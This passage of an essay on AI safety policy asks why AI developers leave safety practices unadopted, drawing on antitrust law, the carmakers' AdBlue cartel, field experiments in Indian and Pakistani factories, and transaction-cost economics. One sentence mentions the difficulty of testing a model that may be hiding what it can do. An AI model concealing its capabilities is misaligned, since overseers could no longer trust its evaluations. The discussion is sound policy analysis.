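Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create an antitrust exemption. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described the exemption as narrow and said it would let companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences.

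In the version that Schiff's office published, the antitrust exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also covers a coordinated delay or limit on AI development. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific security risk and the scope of the restriction. A joint pause after somebody discovers a dangerous ability might therefore qualify, but a general promise to slow down probably would not.

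According to PolicyRisk's *S5105*, companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for security, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. The bill would therefore reduce the expected damages from a pause but not eliminate them.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its supporters also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Reports from September differ on the outcome. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence bill now contained the exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, which suggests they may since have lost it.

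Congress had still not settled the defence bill on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export restrictions. The AI exemption was therefore not yet law. If the final bill leaves it out and Congress doesn't pass it separately before the new members take their seats in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

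Even the existing exemption for cybersecurity is temporary. Congress created it in 2015 to protect companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035.

### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

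Competitors can also agree not to adopt a beneficial practice, and competition law can punish them for it. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition over cleaner diesel exhausts. The two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly.

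From 2009 to 2014 the carmakers coordinated the size of their tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhausts better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission had never before found a cartel based solely on holding back technical development, without price fixing or dividing up customers. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

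The carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to outdo each other, but the Commission accepted that they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose.

AI developers that wrote a common safety standard could make the same mistake if they agreed not to exceed it. Their legal risk would be much lower if the standard were a minimum that each remained free to improve on. Banning agreements not to exceed a standard also protects the "race to the top" that Amodei describes. There is no public evidence that AI developers have secretly agreed to leave out a safety practice, but if they had, the practice would be missing because they had struck a bargain at the public's expense.

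### Which practices the law could be holding back

A developer can hire outside testers, publish its results, strengthen its own safeguards or delay its own model without an agreement with any competitor, so antitrust law can't be the reason a company hasn't done these things. Holland & Knight make the same point about embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing access inside a company.

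Antitrust law is at most a modest obstacle to sharing warnings, since several large companies already share them. It could reasonably make developers cautious about a common standard, especially if they planned to keep models that failed it off the market. The law is most likely to be a serious barrier to a private agreement to slow down, and a company's lawyers might well advise against even discussing one.

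The developers might not slow down even if the law allowed it, because they would still have to divide the burden and check that nobody was cheating. A group of them could test Woodward's offer by bringing the Justice Department a specific plan for a pause. If the department approved the plan and they still didn't sign it, they could no longer convincingly blame the threat of government enforcement, though they could still cite the risk of private lawsuits.

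## Not knowing what works, and firms that do not act on what they know

A developer may fail to adopt a safety practice because somebody lacks information, even when the practice needs no agreement with rivals. Its managers may not know that the practice is worth its cost. They may know this but be unable to prove to customers that they have adopted the practice, so it earns them nothing extra. Or the engineers may understand the practice well but have no say in the decision, or stand to lose from the change.

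A published trial would help managers who don't know whether a practice works, but it wouldn't help customers who can't check that a company is using it, or an engineer who expects to miss a bonus if the launch is delayed.

Two field experiments in ordinary manufacturing suggest that such problems can last, although a defender of the efficiency explanation might expect a firm that ignored a profitable practice to lose business to one that used it. Neither experiment involved safety, but the researchers could measure what the firms gained.

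### Free advice for Indian textile plants

Many large Indian textile firms lacked management practices that are standard elsewhere, such as recording defects systematically. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories, and within three years it led the firms to open more plants.

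Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business. Better-run firms could have taken their customers only by growing, and a shortage of managers' time seemed to prevent that.

The consulting was free, so a 17% gain in productivity doesn't by itself show that a plant should have paid full price for it, especially as the owners couldn't know beforehand whether the advice would be any good.

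The plants' later behaviour gives some support to both sides. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that by 2017 the plants in the original experiment had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Directors' time is limited, so dropping some practices that weren't worth the time may have been sensible. But when a practice disappears because one manager left, it is harder to argue that the firm weighed it and decided to drop it.

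Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. That makes sense if owners copied what they had seen working in their own plants and other firms' owners never saw it.

Even within a firm, good practices don't always spread. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, surveyed about 35,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants in the same firm. Some of this may be efficient, because different plants need different methods. But management practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending or workers' skills, so some of the less productive plants could probably have learned something from the others.

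### A better way to cut footballs

Workers may also have reason to keep useful information from their employers. Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. The most common design has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather by pressing a metal die into them. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. They estimated that it would reduce a firm's total costs by about 1%. Since the average profit margin was 8%, this would raise a typical firm's profits by more than a tenth.

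In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, $300 in cash (the value of the die) to another 18, and nothing to 79. They expected the 35 firms to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the 79 firms that received nothing had also adopted it and had bought 32 dies in nine separate orders, so the die evidently worked.

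When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that their cutters didn't want to. More than 90% of firms paid workers purely by the piece. The die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning, so their pay would fall while the owner kept the savings on material. Some workers told owners that the die didn't save money. The firm that bought 32 dies paid its workers a fixed monthly salary plus a bonus.

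Atkin and colleagues developed a model of this conflict, in which the worker knows whether a new tool works but the owner doesn't. Suppose an owner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a tool will save $500 a month, and that otherwise it will cost him $200 a month in lost output. He expects to lose an average of $60 a month, so he will try the tool only if somebody convinces him it works. But a cutter who would lose $15 a month in piece-rate pay if the owner adopted the tool has reason to say it doesn't work even if it does.

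The owner could solve this by promising the cutter an extra $50 a month if the tool saves material. The cutter then gains $35 a month by telling the truth about a good tool, and the owner still gains $450. The cutter also has no reason to praise a bad tool, which would slow him down without earning him the bonus.

#### Paying workers to show that it works

In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 of them about the die and offered another demonstration. They did the same for the other 15, but also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's wages, if they could show the owner within a month that they could use the die. The die also required a small change to printing. The table leaves out the five firms that had already adopted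 the die.

| What the firm received | Firms not yet using the die | Accepted the bonus offer | Adopted the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder | 13 | – | 0 |
| A reminder, an explanation and a bonus offer | 13 | 8 | 5 |

If the same five firms would have adopted the die anyway, there was only about a 2% chance that all five would be in the bonus group. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though with so few firms the size of the effect is very uncertain.

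The two bonuses came to $270, while the die saved the median firm an estimated $493 a month. An owner who paid the bonuses himself would have recovered the money in less than three weeks, yet none had done so. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners either hadn't thought of it or found it too costly to change how they paid people. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

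The best reply for defenders of the efficiency explanation is that the owners were right to leave the die unused if changing the pay scheme would have caused enough trouble, perhaps because every other worker would then have demanded a bonus. But the trouble would have had to outweigh savings of nearly $6,000 a year for the median firm. An owner who knew what the die could save seems unlikely to have thought it did, though one whose cutters had told him the die saved nothing quite possibly would have.

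According to the research network J-PAL's summary of a later version of the study, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, the researchers rejected the idea that the bonus simply subsidised the switch, which would have fit the efficiency explanation. They judged the payment too small, compared with the costs of adoption, to explain so large an increase. But they didn't test the bonus separately from the explanation given to the owners, so some owners may only have needed to hear why their cutters were complaining.

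Both trials are good evidence that firms can go for years without using practices that would pay, but they don't show how common this is. The researchers also picked practices they already had good reason to think were profitable, whereas many AI safety practices have never had a comparable trial.

Slow adoption is also normal. Atkin and colleagues cite an older finding that it took more than ten years for half of the major American iron and steel firms to adopt an improved type of coke oven. Most AI safety practices are much newer than that, so some may be unadopted only because they haven't had time to spread. But AI developers often copy each other's training methods within months, which suggests they can move quickly when they see a commercial advantage.

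### Safety that customers cannot see

A company's managers may know exactly what a practice is worth and still not adopt it, because customers can't tell whether the company has done so. Suppose that, per user per month, business customers would pay an extra $6 for a properly tested model and testing costs the developer $4. Two developers claim to test thoroughly, but only one does. If customers think each claim has a 50% chance of being true, they will pay only $3 extra, so the honest developer loses $1 per user each month and the dishonest one gains $3.

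The honest developer will probably stop testing. Once customers realise this, they won't pay extra for such claims, and nobody will test, even though customers valued the testing at more than it cost. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car.

An inspector that customers trusted could solve the problem for less than $2 per user. If inspection cost $3 per user, testing and inspection together would cost more than the $6 they were worth to customers, and the market would be better off without them unless testing also protected other people. Cheaper ways of checking what developers do can therefore make a practice worthwhile even if the practice itself costs the same.

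AI developers mostly choose their own safety tests, run them and report the results. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of independent checks on this work. A customer comparing two safety reports can't easily tell whether one model is safer or its developer just didn't look as hard for problems. Rivals, insurers and prospective employees have much the same difficulty, which makes it harder for any of them to reward a careful company.

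If customers could trust safety results, companies should in theory publish them voluntarily. The safest company would publish to stand out. Customers would then think worse of the companies that hadn't, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the most dangerous company hadn't published. This doesn't seem to be happening in China, where SemiAnalysis found published results for very few models. Customers there may not trust the results or care much about them, or publishing may have hidden drawbacks.

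### Why careful development is hard to organise

Employees of AI companies may have interests similar to the football cutters'. Suppose a thorough safety test takes an engineer two weeks and delays a launch. The engineer does the tedious work, while most of the benefit goes to the company or the public. If managers mainly reward people for launching products, engineers have reason to rush the test and call it adequate. The managers may not find out, because they depend on the same engineers to tell them whether more testing would be useful.

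Some people who work on AI safety argue that companies neglect tests that researchers find tedious. They cite OpenAI's release of the full o1 model in December 2024, when critics noticed that the company had run its safety tests on a different version. An OpenAI engineer explained on social media that the company had to write more safety reports because progress was so fast, and that the tests were more to certify that models weren't dangerous than to show off what they could do.

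OpenAI may have judged that the two versions were similar enough that the tests were not worth repeating, so this is weak evidence that the tests were too annoying to run properly. The advice to make tests less tedious is still sensible. Even an engineer who thinks a test is unnecessary will probably run it if it takes an hour instead of two weeks. But companies could end up choosing tests for their convenience, and the most convenient ones may not find the most serious problems.

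People also tend to ignore rules that seem excessive. In one second-hand account from a high-security biology laboratory, highly educated staff who had trained for about a month before entering put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. The person telling the story thought they had become overconfident because nothing had gone wrong before. This is only an anecdote, but the mistake is easy to make. A laboratory with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each day has an 82% chance of getting through 200 working days without one, so its staff could be careless for most of a year and see no reason to stop.

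Knowledge may also fail to reach the people who make decisions. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Worried engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers treated the strike as a maintenance problem and didn't obtain them. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

Researchers who study organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, recommend investigating near misses and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do. At an AI company, this could mean allowing an engineer of any rank who finds a dangerous fault to stop a launch. There would also be more false alarms. If 20 engineers can each stop a launch, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so without good reason, there is a 64% chance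 that at least one of them will. The company would therefore need a quick way to review their decisions.

Some people doubt that a company can do this while trying to be fast. They argue that staff can have only one top priority, and that if managers ask for both speed and reliability, staff will use each as an excuse for falling short on the other. This may be too pessimistic, since airlines are both punctual and safe. But airlines had decades to develop their procedures, whereas AI developers have to revise theirs with every new generation of models.

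No public survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly measure how much these problems matter at AI companies. The 2023 survey of experts didn't ask which practices companies had skipped or why. A better survey would ask engineers and managers at the same company, separately and anonymously, how long each practice takes and whether it is worth doing. If the engineers thought a missing practice was worthwhile and the managers had never heard of it, the problem would be internal communication. If both groups thought it was a waste of time, the efficiency explanation would be more plausible.

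### How much the experts know

Expert agreement is also weaker evidence that a practice works than it may seem. The experts who endorsed third-party audits in the 2023 survey didn't have to say how much an audit reduces the chance of an accident. Someone can be confident that audits help without knowing whether they prevent half of all accidents or one in a thousand. Engineers were confident about the Michigan home retrofits too, and the results were disappointing.

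The research behind the experts' opinions has often had little outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations in some detail, but none cited a replication, audit or test of its central claim by an outside team.

Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie was the only person to classify them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0% to 27.8%. The measure is also rather harsh, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears. The result justifies a larger study, which Navaie has begun, but it isn't enough to show that the field's findings are unreliable.

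Part of the difficulty is that safety researchers have to show that something won't happen. Suppose a safeguard has a probability *p* of failing each time somebody attacks it, and it survives *n* independent attacks. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, which is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

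After 3,000 test attacks without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million attacks, also without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

Lack of knowledge explains some missing practices better than others. Developers already have fairly mature methods for keeping images of child sexual abuse out of their training data, and the main obstacle is getting everyone to use them. They are much less sure how to test a model that may be hiding what it can do.

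### Who pays to find out

If nobody knows whether a practice works, a developer may be right not to adopt it. Suppose a practice costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of working. If it is worth $50 million to the developer when it works and nothing when it doesn't, its expected value is $15 million, which is less than it costs.

Now suppose a trial could settle the question. The developer would adopt the practice only if it worked, and would then gain $30 million. There is a 30% chance of that, so the trial is worth $9 million to the developer. If the trial costs $12 million, the developer won't pay for it alone. But the result would be just as useful to four other developers in the same position, so the trial is worth $45 million to the five together.

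The five companies could split the cost of the trial at $2.4 million each, but each would rather let the other four pay and then read the results. This is free-riding again, though on a much smaller scale than among the public. Each company's decision not to adopt an unproven practice is efficient given what it knows, but their collective failure to run the trial is inefficient.

Companies sometimes publish useful results at their own expense. Anthropic's detailed figures on its classifiers, for example, could help other developers decide whether to build something similar. But a company has less reason to publish when it finds that one of its safeguards doesn't work. If companies publish mostly successes, their rivals will overestimate how well safeguards work and may repeat the same failures.

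Joint funding is an obvious solution. The Frontier Model Forum set up a safety research fund with an initial $10 million, less than the single trial in the example would have cost. American airlines go further by pooling safety data with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can reveal hazards that no airline would notice in its own records. Without a similar arrangement, AI developers will learn much of what they know from accidents such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

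Outsiders can also pay for trials. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, supported the football trial, and the Indian plants received their consulting free. Governments and foundations could fund trials of AI safety practices too, but these would need more help from the companies. The researchers in Sialkot only had to find out which firms were using the die. To test an AI company's safeguards properly, researchers would need access to its models and records of past failures, which the company may not want to give.

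## How an efficiency explanation can be tested

A defender of the efficiency explanation can always find another cost. If engineers dislike running a safety test, overcoming their reluctance is a cost. If managers have never heard of the test, finding out about it would have been a cost too. If we treat every obstacle as a cost, no missing practice could have been worth adopting. No evidence could then count against the explanation, but it would no longer explain why a particular practice is missing.

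### "Whatever is, is efficient"

The economist Armen Alchian reportedly taught his students that "Whatever is, is efficient." *Fake Explanations in Modern Science*, a post by BenjaminLyons on the forum LessWrong, defends this maxim. It argues that a situation is inefficient only if somebody passes up a benefit for no reason, and that people always have some reason. It counts any reason as a cost, including embarrassment or not wanting to make one's mother sad. It also calls the prisoner's dilemma efficient, because the prisoners' incentives and limited information constrain them just as a shortage of steel would.

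On this view, the three developers in the earlier example are right to leave a practice out whether it costs more than it is worth, an agreement would be too expensive, or they don't know that it works. Because the explanation fits all three cases equally well, it can't help anyone choose a remedy. A standard contract, for example, would help only if the obstacle was the expense of an agreement.

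One reader of the post made a similar objection. Suppose you see $20 on the street and mean to pick it up, but a song from a passing car distracts you and you walk on. Saying that your attention lapsed is more useful than saying that you valued identifying the song more than the money, because it helps predict what you will do next time.

Dahlman (1979) worked through the argument more carefully in *The Problem of Externality*, using the example of a steel mill whose smoke dirties a neighbouring laundry's linen. The laundry's owner could pay the mill to produce less smoke. If arranging this would cost more than the clean linen is worth, the two businesses are better off leaving things as they are. This holds whether the cost of making a deal is fixed or grows with the deal's size.

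Dahlman argued that all transaction costs come from a lack of information. For example, nobody would need to police a contract if they knew beforehand who would break it.

The owner might also be mistaken about the cost of a deal. Suppose clean linen is worth $1,000 to him, the mill would cut its smoke for $600, and negotiating would cost $200. He would gain $200 from a deal. But if he thinks negotiating would cost $500, he expects to lose $100 and puts up with the smoke. Dahlman thought this was the only kind of case that might count as inefficient, and even here the owner made the best decision he could with the information he had. Calling it inefficient requires assuming that he should have known better or that somebody else knew better.

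Dahlman concluded that, on this reasoning, "if it exists it must be optimal", and acknowledged that many economists would find this unpalatable. He meant that nobody can prove by reasoning alone that a market has failed, not that we should leave everything as it is. Anyone who says a market has failed is claiming that some other arrangement, usually one involving the government, would do better, and that claim needs evidence.

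### Comparing real alternatives

Much of this argument came from the economist Harold Demsetz, who complained in 1969 that his colleagues were comparing the real world with an ideal one in which transactions cost nothing. He called this the "Nirvana approach". Dahlman recounts that Demsetz accused one prominent economist of believing that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different. Dahlman himself compared the approach to working out fares for a railway between Los Angeles and New York by first assuming that transport is free.

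Four decades later, Demsetz (2011), in *The Problem of Social Cost: What Problem?*, made the same point with freight. If sending goods by rail costs more than the shipment is worth, nobody calls the missing shipment inefficient, and Demsetz saw no reason to treat a missing deal differently when the obstacle is the cost of transacting. He also warned against imagining a "Nirvana State" that knows all the facts and can act on them more cheaply than private parties. If it costs a landowner too much to check how a tenant treats the land, for example, there is no reason to suppose an official could do it for less.

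The comparison with freight is a good answer to people who ignore transaction costs, but it doesn't show that those costs have to stay as they are. Someone who recommends Wyoming's oil field rules to Texas, for example, is comparing two real places. Changing the rules also costs something, as building a better railway does, so we still have to ask whether it would be worth it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) proposed a test of efficiency that he called remediableness. He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain after subtracting the cost of switching.

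Suppose the three developers could gain 6 from a practice, but a private agreement would cost them 9. A proposed shared inspector would cost 4, leaving a gain of 2. If setting up the inspector's office costs 1, the developers would be better off by 1, so their current situation fails Williamson's test. If setup costs 3, the proposal would leave them worse off, so the current situation passes.

Williamson allowed an exception when the obstacles to a better arrangement are "unfair". An established company's past investment might be a good reason to delay a change, but its efforts to crush a competitor would not be. The exception is sensible, but it makes the test depend partly on a value judgement. When small oil producers in Texas blocked compulsory unitization, they could say they were protecting their livelihoods, while the large producers could say the small ones were protecting a privilege.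 People who disagree about whether the obstacle was unfair will also disagree about whether the result was efficient.

A more practical weakness is that an arrangement can pass the test because nobody has thought of a better one yet. When an arrangement passes, we should therefore keep looking for alternatives, especially if the possible gains are large.

### Where one kind of cost ends and the other begins

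We can test whether a practice is missing because of its own cost or because of the cost of reaching an agreement only if we can tell the two costs apart. Schlag (2013), in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem*, argues that nobody can separate them cleanly. Economists usually count finding someone to deal with as a transaction cost, but employment agencies, brokers and dating sites produce that service. The same expense can therefore be a transaction cost to the customer and a production cost to the broker. Schlag thinks the problem is worse in a modern economy, where many companies mainly produce and process information.

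Outside testing of AI models has the same problem, because the developer makes one payment for two benefits. A tester who finds a dangerous fault helps make the model safer, which is the purpose of the practice. The tester's report also gives customers and rivals a reason to trust the developer, which makes it cheaper for them to deal with the developer.

Schlag mainly criticized a group of legal scholars associated with the University of Chicago, who advise courts to reduce transaction costs but leave production costs to the market. Their advice requires them to classify every cost as one or the other. Schlag explicitly set aside Williamson's kind of analysis.

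Testing why a practice is missing requires only a change that affects either the cost of agreeing on it or the cost of carrying it out, and leaves the other roughly the same. If an industry body writes a standard confidentiality contract, the developers' lawyers will have less to negotiate, but their engineers will take just as long to test a model. Whether testing then becomes more common would give us some evidence about why it was missing, even if we haven't decided which kind of cost the tester's fee is.

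We have to define transaction costs before looking at the results. Allen (1999) surveyed the subject in *Transaction Costs* and found two definitions in use. The narrow one covers only the cost of transferring property rights, as in a sale, while the broad one covers the cost of establishing and protecting those rights anywhere, including inside a company. Under the narrow definition, an economy run by one giant company would have no transaction costs. Demsetz still preferred that definition because he feared that the broad one would make the term tautological. Allen thinks the choice should depend on the question being studied.

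Attempts to measure transaction costs directly have had mixed results. Two economic historians, John Wallis and Douglass North, estimated that the share of the American economy devoted to transactions grew from 25% in 1870 to 40% in 1970. They had to classify each occupation as either producing things or arranging transactions, although many jobs involve both. A critic showed that slightly changing this classification would change the estimate. A more modest and probably more useful study of contracts at a naval shipyard put the cost of organising the work at about 14% of total costs. It estimated that choosing the wrong kind of contract could raise the organising cost by as much as 70%.

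Some transaction costs also never appear in anyone's accounts. In Allen's example, an insurer can't see whether its customers are careful. Instead of paying to monitor them, it sells them a policy with a deductible, so that they bear part of any loss. The cost is the extra cover that the customers wanted but couldn't buy. Similarly, developers that think an agreement is hopeless won't spend anything on negotiating it, so small legal bills don't show that agreement would be easy.

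### Making the claim testable

Williamson admitted that people could use a transaction cost to explain anything after the fact, which had given the idea a bad name. In his view, a transaction cost explains a choice only if it differs between the alternatives, and a theory of these costs has to make predictions that could be wrong.

Williamson's theory predicts that companies will buy standard goods from suppliers but will often make highly specialised ones themselves. A supplier that builds a machine for one customer can't easily sell it to anyone else, and the customer can't easily find another supplier, so each can take advantage of the other if conditions change. Researchers can measure how specialised a machine is without knowing who makes it, so they could find that the prediction is wrong. Williamson reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his approach by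 2006, and that the results broadly supported it. Allen argues that the existence of serious tests refutes the charge that the whole subject is a tautology.

These tests mostly concern how companies organise their business. Even if companies reliably choose the cheaper of two ways to obtain a machine, they may overlook a third way, or a safety practice that would benefit them all.

Defenders of the efficiency explanation should likewise name the important costs in advance, measure them without using the adoption decision as evidence, and say what result would count against the explanation. Fowlie and colleagues' study of home retrofits did this well, because it could have found that the retrofits saved more than they cost.

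For example, suppose somebody claims that AI developers keep their safety test results private because publishing them would help attackers. We could ask independent security experts to sort a sample of results by how useful they would be to an attacker, without telling them which ones the developers had published. If the claim is right, developers should mostly publish the harmless results and withhold the dangerous ones. If they withhold both equally often, the claim is wrong. Someone defending it might then suggest that developers withhold results because they fear lawsuits. That could be true, but it is a new explanation and needs its own test.

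### Five tests

For these tests, the efficiency explanation must be the narrow claim that carrying out a practice costs all the developers together more than it is worth to them. The cost of reaching an agreement is part of the rival explanation that bargaining has failed. For each explanation, the table shows what we should expect if it is the main reason a practice has not been adopted.

| Test | The practice costs too much | Bargaining has failed | Companies are waiting for rivals | Companies don't know it works |
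|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement becomes easier, but the practice costs the same | No change | Adoption rises | Adoption rises if companies now expect rivals to join | Little change |
| A law binds everyone | Companies want it repealed | Companies want it kept and enforced | Companies comply willingly and continue if it lapses | Companies may object at first but continue once they see results |
| New evidence shows that the practice works | Little change | Little change | Little change | Adoption rises |
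| The practice benefits its adopter alone | Still missing | Adopted | Adopted | Can still be missing |
| Companies ask for binding rules on themselves | Unlikely | Likely | Fairly likely, though a common starting date may be enough | Unlikely |

#### Easier agreement

A standard contract or an easy way to check compliance should increase adoption only if the difficulty of agreeing had held the developers back. The new arrangement also has to address the actual obstacle. For example, permission to hold meetings won't help much if the developers can already talk but can't stop each other from cheating.

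#### A law that binds everyone

Companies have to obey the law whether or not they like the practice it requires, so compliance alone shows very little. Better evidence is whether they lobby for repeal, do more than the law requires, or continue the practice if the law expires. They would drop the practice after expiry both in a prisoner's dilemma and if it cost them too much, but only in the prisoner's dilemma would they want the law back.

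Opposition from companies doesn't show that a law is bad for society, since the public may gain more from the practice than the developers lose.

#### New evidence

A company that already knows how well a practice works should hardly react to a trial that confirms it. If many companies adopt the practice soon after a convincing trial, they probably hadn't known. This test works only if the people who make the decision hear about the trial and believe it. The football makers in Sialkot might not have believed a trial while their cutters were telling them otherwise.

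#### Practices that benefit only their adopter

Allen quotes the economist Steven Cheung's remark that transaction costs are the costs that don't exist for Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. A company is in much the same position when a practice benefits only the company, because it doesn't need to make a deal with anyone.

We can test an efficiency explanation by comparing practices that cost about the same. If developers adopt nearly all of the practices that benefit only themselves but few of those that mostly benefit others, cost is not the main obstacle. If both kinds are missing equally often, we should suspect cost or a lack of knowledge. The Indian textile plants went without practices that would have raised their own productivity, so a failed bargain with competitors can't explain why they didn't adopt them.

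#### Asking for rules

Companies rarely ask the government to impose costs on them that bring no benefit, so if they ask for a rule that would bind both them and their rivals, they probably value having their rivals bound. This evidence is weaker when companies have other reasons to ask for rules, as they often do.

### Tests that can mislead

It is tempting to see what happens when a practice becomes cheaper. Unfortunately, this should increase adoption under all four explanations. Suppose the cost of the practice falls by 3 in the earlier examples:

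- If the practice cost 14 and was worth 12 to the developers, it now costs 11 and is worth adopting.
- If bargaining had failed because an agreement cost 9 and the surplus was only 6, the surplus is now 15 and the developers can afford the agreement.
- If a developer had to be 75% sure that its rivals would adopt the practice, it now has to be only 37.5% sure.
- If developers thought a practice costing 10 was worth only 8, it now costs 7 and looks worthwhile even to them.

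If developers start using a safeguard after its computing cost drops, we learn that cost mattered, but not that the safeguard previously cost more than it was worth.

Adoption after an accident is also hard to interpret. An accident shows companies that a danger is real, but it also alarms their customers and insurers, makes legislation more likely, and gives every company a reason to act at the same time. Any of these could lead companies to adopt a practice.

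The most common difficulty with requests for regulation is that large companies may be trying to burden smaller rivals. Companies that would still support a rule exempting small companies are less likely to be trying to keep newcomers out. But if a small company could cause as much harm as a large one, a sincere supporter might also oppose the exemption. A company also risks little by asking for a rule that has no chance of passing, so its lobbyists' comments on the text of an actual bill are better evidence than its chief executive's support for regulation in general.

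Laws have a similar problem because governments don't pass them at random. Legislators may wait until most companies already follow a practice, in which case researchers may credit the law with adoption that came before it. A law can also make the practice cheaper by creating a market for specialist suppliers, so low compliance costs don't prove that the practice would have been inexpensive for a company acting alone before the law.

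Finally, researchers have to define the practice before they count the companies that have adopted it. Otherwise an agreement may seem to have increased outside testing when it has only led companies to hire testers who are shown very little.

### Do people make the bargains they should?

Researchers have tested whether people reach efficient bargains in the laboratory, after lawsuits and in the land market, and have found that the answer depends heavily on the circumstances.

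In a 1982 experiment, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave small groups of students a list of possible payments. A coin toss decided which student could choose from the list without the others' agreement. The others could offer that student part of their own payment in return for a different choice. For example, the student who chose might get $10 from one option and leave the other student $1, while another option paid the two of them $16 in total. The students could talk face to face, and the experimenters enforced whatever they agreed.

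The great majority of groups chose the option with the largest total payoff, as the Coase theorem predicts. But many controllers shared the money equally, although they could have got more by choosing alone. The students evidently cared about fairness as well as money.

This is good evidence that people can bargain efficiently when it is easy. The groups were small, everyone could see what was at stake, and nobody could break the agreement. A group of companies negotiating over a secret research programme might also be small, but they would not all be able to see what was at stake, and a company could break the agreement.

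The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth looked for the same kind of bargain outside the laboratory. In a 1999 study, he interviewed lawyers from twenty American nuisance cases, in which people had sued over problems such as noise or smells and a court had granted or refused an order to stop the nuisance. If the court had given the right to the side that valued it less, the other side could have offered to buy it. The parties didn't bargain after the judgment in any of the cases. Most of the lawyers thought the parties wouldn't have bargained if the other side had won, either. They said the neighbours were bitter towards each other and reluctant to trade such rights for cash.

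A defender of the efficiency explanation could say that the courts had given the right to whoever valued it most, so there was nothing left to trade. That might be true of many of the cases. But if the lawyers are right, the opposite judgments would have lasted too, and only one of the two possible judgments in each case can have given the right to the side that would pay more for it. The defender could then count the neighbours' bitterness as a cost, which would make either outcome efficient. This repeats the circular argument, because no interview result could have counted against it.

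The study's sample of twenty cases is also small, and the lawyers were guessing what would have happened after a different judgment. People who fight a case to the end have usually failed to settle it earlier, so they may be unusually bad at bargaining with each other. Businesses that expect to deal with each other again might bargain more successfully.

Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie (2014) studied a market in which people had much longer to make a deal. In the early nineteenth century, Georgia held lotteries to give away large areas of land taken from Native Americans. Surveyors had divided the land into parcels, which were larger in some areas than in others. If land had been easy to buy and sell, farmers should soon have combined or divided the parcels into farms of whatever size worked best, and similar land should have ended up in farms of similar size.

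Farms remained larger where the surveyors had drawn larger parcels, and this effect took well over a century to disappear. Differences in land quality can't easily explain it, because the comparison was between similar areas. Some farmers may have found it expensive to move existing fences and buildings, which would be a production cost, but that is a less plausible explanation for the first years after the lotteries, when there was little to move.

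The three studies are broadly consistent with each other and with what happened in the oil fields. People usually found the efficient outcome when bargaining was easy and somebody enforced the result. They found it slowly, or not at all, when they had to deal with many owners or with a neighbour they had come to hate. So it is risky to assume that a practice can't be worthwhile just because nobody has bargained for it. We can't tell from these studies how often a missing practice would have been worth adopting, because the researchers chose situations where a bargain might be possible.

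### How far to change our minds

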